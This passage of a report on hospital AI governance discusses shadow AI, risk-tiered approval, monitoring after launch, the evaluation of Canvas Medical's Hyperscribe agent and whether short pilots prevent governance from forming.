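Vendors are also selling faster. HFMA (2025) quotes Harpreet Mangat, strategy chief at the AI company Hippocratic AI, as saying that selling a new technology to a hospital used to take 18 months to two years, but some hospitals now sign contracts within two weeks. Mangat has an incentive to describe sales as fast, but even a few deals that quick would be signed before the committee's next monthly meeting.

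Employees can now build a tool before a committee can schedule a discussion of it. A product manager at Oracle described how AI could help someone build an application in a day (Josephson, 2026, *AI governance has to follow the work*). A nurse might use AI to build a small program that sorts referrals, share it with two colleagues and find six months later that the clinic depends on it. If it breaks, there is no vendor to call, and the nurse may have changed jobs. In a survey of 151 health care leaders, 70 percent had found a tool built with AI that was handling patient data without IT's knowledge (Pogorelec, 2026, *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*).

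Surescripts, a company that carries electronic prescriptions, deals with this by giving employees rules in advance on which AI models they may use, for which purposes and in which computing environments. An employee can then start a permitted project without waiting for a meeting, and knows when to ask for help. Josephson doesn't report how often employees follow the rules. Such rules also need frequent revision. A clinical informatics leader at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences told TechTarget that an AI policy is out of date as soon as a committee passes it.

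Many hospitals are trying to shorten the queue by matching the review to the risk. University Hospitals in Cleveland planned three channels for 2026, which its chief information officer, Robert Eardley, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*:

- The hospital approves some uses automatically when they pose "no material risk".
- Applications from known and trusted vendors get a quick review.
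- Higher-risk tools get a comprehensive evaluation.

Parkview Health in Indiana sorts AI tools into high, medium and low risk, with rigorous validation for those that influence diagnosis or treatment, according to *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review.

If half of the eight monthly requests were low-risk and approved automatically, the committee with 24 tools waiting would have only four new tools to review each month and could clear its backlog in a year. But Eardley was describing a plan, and neither hospital has reported how its tiers affected waiting times or safety.

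The main danger is putting a tool in the wrong tier. Parkview counts scheduling among its lower-risk uses, and most scheduling software is fairly harmless, but the missed-appointments model, which could have harmed patients in wheelchairs, was also a scheduling tool. The person who fills in the intake form often wants the tool and may see no risk in it.

A quicker review for trusted vendors has a different weakness, because a good vendor can sell a poor tool. Epic is one of the most familiar vendors to US hospitals, but the first version of its sepsis alert performed much worse in independent tests than in Epic's own. A quick review makes sense for security and contract terms, but the hospital still has to test how well each clinical tool performs.

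Random checks would catch few mistakes by themselves. If a hospital automatically approves 48 tools a year and two belong in a higher tier, checking five at random has only a one-in-five chance of finding at least one of them. A better safeguard would be to deny automatic approval to any tool that uses patient data, affects who gets care or how soon, or writes anything in the record. Every automatically approved tool should also go into the inventory and lose its approval if its purpose changes. For example, a program that writes reminder letters might later be used to decide which patients to remind first.

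Faster approval won't necessarily win people's trust. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, agree that slow review encourages unapproved use, but argue that hospitals also need to be open about their tools and involve patients and staff. Their example is a data platform that Palantir supplies to the NHS in England. NHS England credits it with about 110,000 extra patients treated in operating theatres, yet about 60,000 people withdrew their records over roughly four months in 2026. That is about one in a thousand people in England, too few to show a collapse in public trust. But a useful system can still lose political support, as it did in July when a parliamentary committee recommended preparing to drop the platform.

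### Approved and then forgotten

Checks on AI tools tend to lapse after launch. A launch has a date, a project team and a department waiting for the result, but eighteen months later the team has moved on and nobody is asking when the next check is due. At the Los Angeles meeting, leaders described elaborate reviews before launch but said much less about what happened to the tools afterwards. Ambient scribes were a partial exception, as some received decent ongoing checks.

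The same emphasis on launch appears in *Validation and Trust*, an August 2026 report by the research firm KLAS and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large Pittsburgh health system. The report draws on 27 health care leaders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers*. Of those leaders, 25 (93%) had deployed AI from outside vendors.

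Those 25 seem to be the leaders who answered the questions about testing. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 23 of them (92%) said they evaluated such tools before launch, but only 11 had a data platform or other environment for doing so. At least 12 must therefore have tested them some other way. Their methods ranged from formal test cases to small pilots, and some found it hard to test AI inside a vendor's platform. UPMC's announcement of the report gives no figure for how many check tools after launch.

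*CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the leaders described their AI strategy as developing or ad hoc, and one person (4 percent) called it advanced. The sample is very small, and UPMC has an interest in the shortage it reports because it has developed its own testing platform. The survey is still a useful reminder that "we test our tools" can mean very different things.

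The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) repeats the more reassuring 2024 figure of 79 percent for monitoring after launch, but the figure doesn't show what hospitals did with the results.

Monitoring often prompts no action because nobody has agreed in advance what result is bad enough to act on. If a sepsis alert's AUROC slips from 0.80 to 0.78, then 0.77 and then 0.75, each quarterly report shows only a small change. A committee could avoid this by setting a rule before launch, for example that after two consecutive results below 0.76, the owner must find the cause within two weeks or pause the alert.

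*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, the scoping review that linked useful monitoring to corrective steps, shows why a single limit isn't enough. The review screened 628 records and found only 18 studies that met its criteria. One found that a model could still rank patients well even when its predicted risks had become inaccurate. For example, 20 percent of the patients it gave a 10 percent risk might turn out to have the condition. Another study found important changes in the incoming data that barely affected average performance.

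A worse score can mean that a tool is working. If an alert prompts early treatment, fewer patients develop the condition it predicted, so the tool's predictions look wrong. One study in the review showed that retraining a model on such results could do harm. A score that crosses a limit should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an automatic change to the model.

The studies also describe how hospitals used their monitoring results. One imaging service changed the rules that sent scans to its AI tools, fixed technical faults and replaced a model. Another had consultants read scans a second time, looked for the causes of missed cases and compared software versions after an update. A hospital that monitored a model for blood cultures used the results to judge whether the model needed correcting, and found that its performance was stable. These examples show that monitoring can lead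 to action or to a sound decision to leave a tool alone. But most of the 18 studies come from rich countries, many are from radiology, and the review found no good comparisons of different monitoring systems.

The review found little direct evidence of how hospitals retire models. Retirement is easy to postpone because leaving a tool on takes no effort, while switching it off may annoy the few people who still use it. One solution would be for each approval to expire after, say, two years. The hospital would then switch the tool off unless its owner could show recent checks and evidence that people use it. It would need to warn wards well beforehand, so that nurses don't lose an alert they rely on just because somebody missed a form.

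### A scribe that its maker kept checking

Continuing checks can work when the organisation that collects the complaints can also change the software. Canvas Medical built an AI agent called Hyperscribe into the electronic health record it makes. The agent listens to a consultation and turns it into separate updates to the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a medication order. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitored and revised it.

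Clinicians could type a comment during or after a consultation without leaving the record. They left 107 comments between September and December 2025. The project team linked each one to an internal record of what it found and did. Some comments covered more than one subject.

| Problem | Comments | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete chart updates, such as a plan of one sentence | 42 | A new method of detecting what the chart needed, and instructions that users could customise |
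| Awkward recording controls | 22 | Permanent play, pause and stop buttons, and a status indicator |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | Settings for each user's preferred structure |
| Words attributed to the wrong speaker | 8 | Clearer instructions to the AI, and a different speech-to-text provider |

Another 26 comments included praise. Speaker errors were a small category, but they can still matter. In one, a patient had talked about her father's psychiatric problems, and Hyperscribe recorded them as her own.

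In September, the team found that 79 percent of comments reported errors and 14 percent were positive. By December, those shares were 30 and 45 percent, and complaints about speakers and short plans had almost stopped. But these percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and the commenters were early adopters who may be unusually keen. Counting comments also gives a confusing button the same weight as a dangerous mistake. Shah and colleagues list contamination between different patients' data among the problems needing longer investigation, and its cause is still unclear.

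For the other measurement, 20 clinicians wrote two scoring guides for each of 823 cases, setting out what a good record of the visit should contain. The team then ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on every case. The original had a median score of 84.0 percent. The next three, which changed the instructions, the structure of the data and the way the software detected what to record, scored between 83.3 and 83.9. The fifth used newer underlying AI models and scored 94.7, and the last two stayed close to that.

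Shah and colleagues conclude that the newer models probably improved quality more than the team's own changes did. This weakens the claim that monitoring made the agent better, but the team still needed the scores to learn that most of its changes had not raised overall quality. The scoring could not detect awkward buttons, which users noticed at once. The improvement from the newer models also shows how much a tool can change when its vendor replaces the underlying model. The next replacement could make the notes worse, and a hospital that didn't know about it would have no reason to check.

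The clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring guides, about half a year's work for one full-time employee. Running the tests on a new version then cost about $3,600. A vendor can spread those costs over all its customers, but a hospital with 100 tools can't do this for each one. A hospital could still copy the comment box at little cost and ask the vendor for its scores before and after each update. It would need to treat those scores with some caution because the vendor would be testing its own product. The same caution applies to this study, since the company that made Hyperscribe also led the evaluation.

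### Do pilots end too soon for governance to form?

Some hospitals have no AI governance programme, though HFMA's 2025 survey suggests that their number is falling. *Health system adoption of AI outpaces internal governance and strategy* (HFMA, 2025) reports that nearly 70 percent of the finance chiefs who responded said their health system had some AI governance structure, up from 40 percent in 2024. If the two years' samples are comparable, at least three in seven of those structures were new since 2024. Most had not existed long enough for anyone to know whether they would survive a change of leadership or a bad budget.

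A health system can also have "some governance" without having a mature programme. Only 18 percent of health systems had what HFMA called a mature programme, meaning a later-stage governance structure and an AI strategy that was complete or still evolving. Another 38 percent had a comprehensive AI strategy but no established governance.

Lack of money could explain why some programmes don't mature, but the evidence is indirect because the survey question was about resources for adopting AI, not for overseeing it. More than 80 percent of all respondents said they didn't have enough resources to adopt AI, compared with half of those with mature programmes. These figures imply that at least about 87 percent of the health systems without mature programmes were short of resources. However, half of the mature programmes had also formed without enough resources.

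*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, argues that hospitals often work out their governance by dealing with problems that arise in daily use. A three-month pilot may end before anybody argues about who can update the tool or whether doctors must follow its advice, so nobody has a reason to write a rule.

The argument comes from the First Hospital of Hebei Medical University in China, which introduced several AI tools over 18 months. One collected patients' symptoms before they saw a doctor. It ran for more than a year in five outpatient departments and recorded over 24,000 completed interactions. Another gave treatment suggestions to meetings of cancer specialists. The doctors weren't sure how much weight to give the suggestions, so the hospital suspended the tool. The hospital resumed using it after managers made clear that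 the suggestions were only advice and that specialists would make the decisions.

The rule for the cancer tool is a good example of one that grew out of use. The doctors' confusion showed where the hospital needed a rule, though a committee writing policy in advance might have produced the same one. Other parts of the story fit the theory less well, because the hospital set up a medical AI laboratory by formal order before it used the tools widely, and it registered the cancer tool with a national regulator before launch. The article describes these early steps as a "minimal institutional foundation" that later grew.

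A larger limitation is that the study covers only one hospital, where the tools stayed in use, so it includes no short pilot that failed to produce governance. Its authors work at the hospital or its university, and some helped to document the project as it happened. They reconstructed events from 17 internal documents, which are better evidence than memory but record only what the hospital chose to write down.

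Shadow AI is also a problem for the theory that daily use is enough to produce governance. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* describes widespread use of AI by hospital doctors without institutional oversight. If the theory were right, that use should have led to governance. The theory could still hold in a narrower form, in which use leads to governance only when it causes a visible conflict between departments. A tool that sends advice to a whole cancer team soon causes such a conflict, but a doctor who quietly consults ChatGPT does not.

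Records from pilots could help to separate this explanation from a lack of money or authority.

| Main obstacle | What the records should show | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little use | The pilot stopped before any disputes about ownership, updates or clinical decisions | A longer pilot, with no extra money for governance |
| Too little money | Staff agreed rules and planned checks but had no time to carry them out | Paid hours for checking, with a pilot of the same length |
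| Too little authority | Staff did the checks and recommended changes, but departments ignored them | Power to pause the tool, with the same pilot and budget |

The two English funding schemes can't separate the effect of funding from the effect of organised use of the tools, because the two tended to stop together. A funder could separate them by randomly assigning pilots to get an extra year of running time, paid time for oversight, both or neither. Two years later, researchers would check which hospitals had an owner for the tool, regular checks and a record of acting on problems. To test whether authority makes a difference, the funder could also require half the hospitals in each group to give the owner written power to pause the tool.

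What a hospital should do first depends on which explanation is right. If the JMIR explanation is right, the hospital should run fewer pilots for longer and expect to revise its rules as disputes arise. If money is the main obstacle, longer pilots would only leave more tools running without checks. Either way, before the first patient uses a tool, the hospital should name someone who can stop it, because the first serious problem may come before there is a rule for it.
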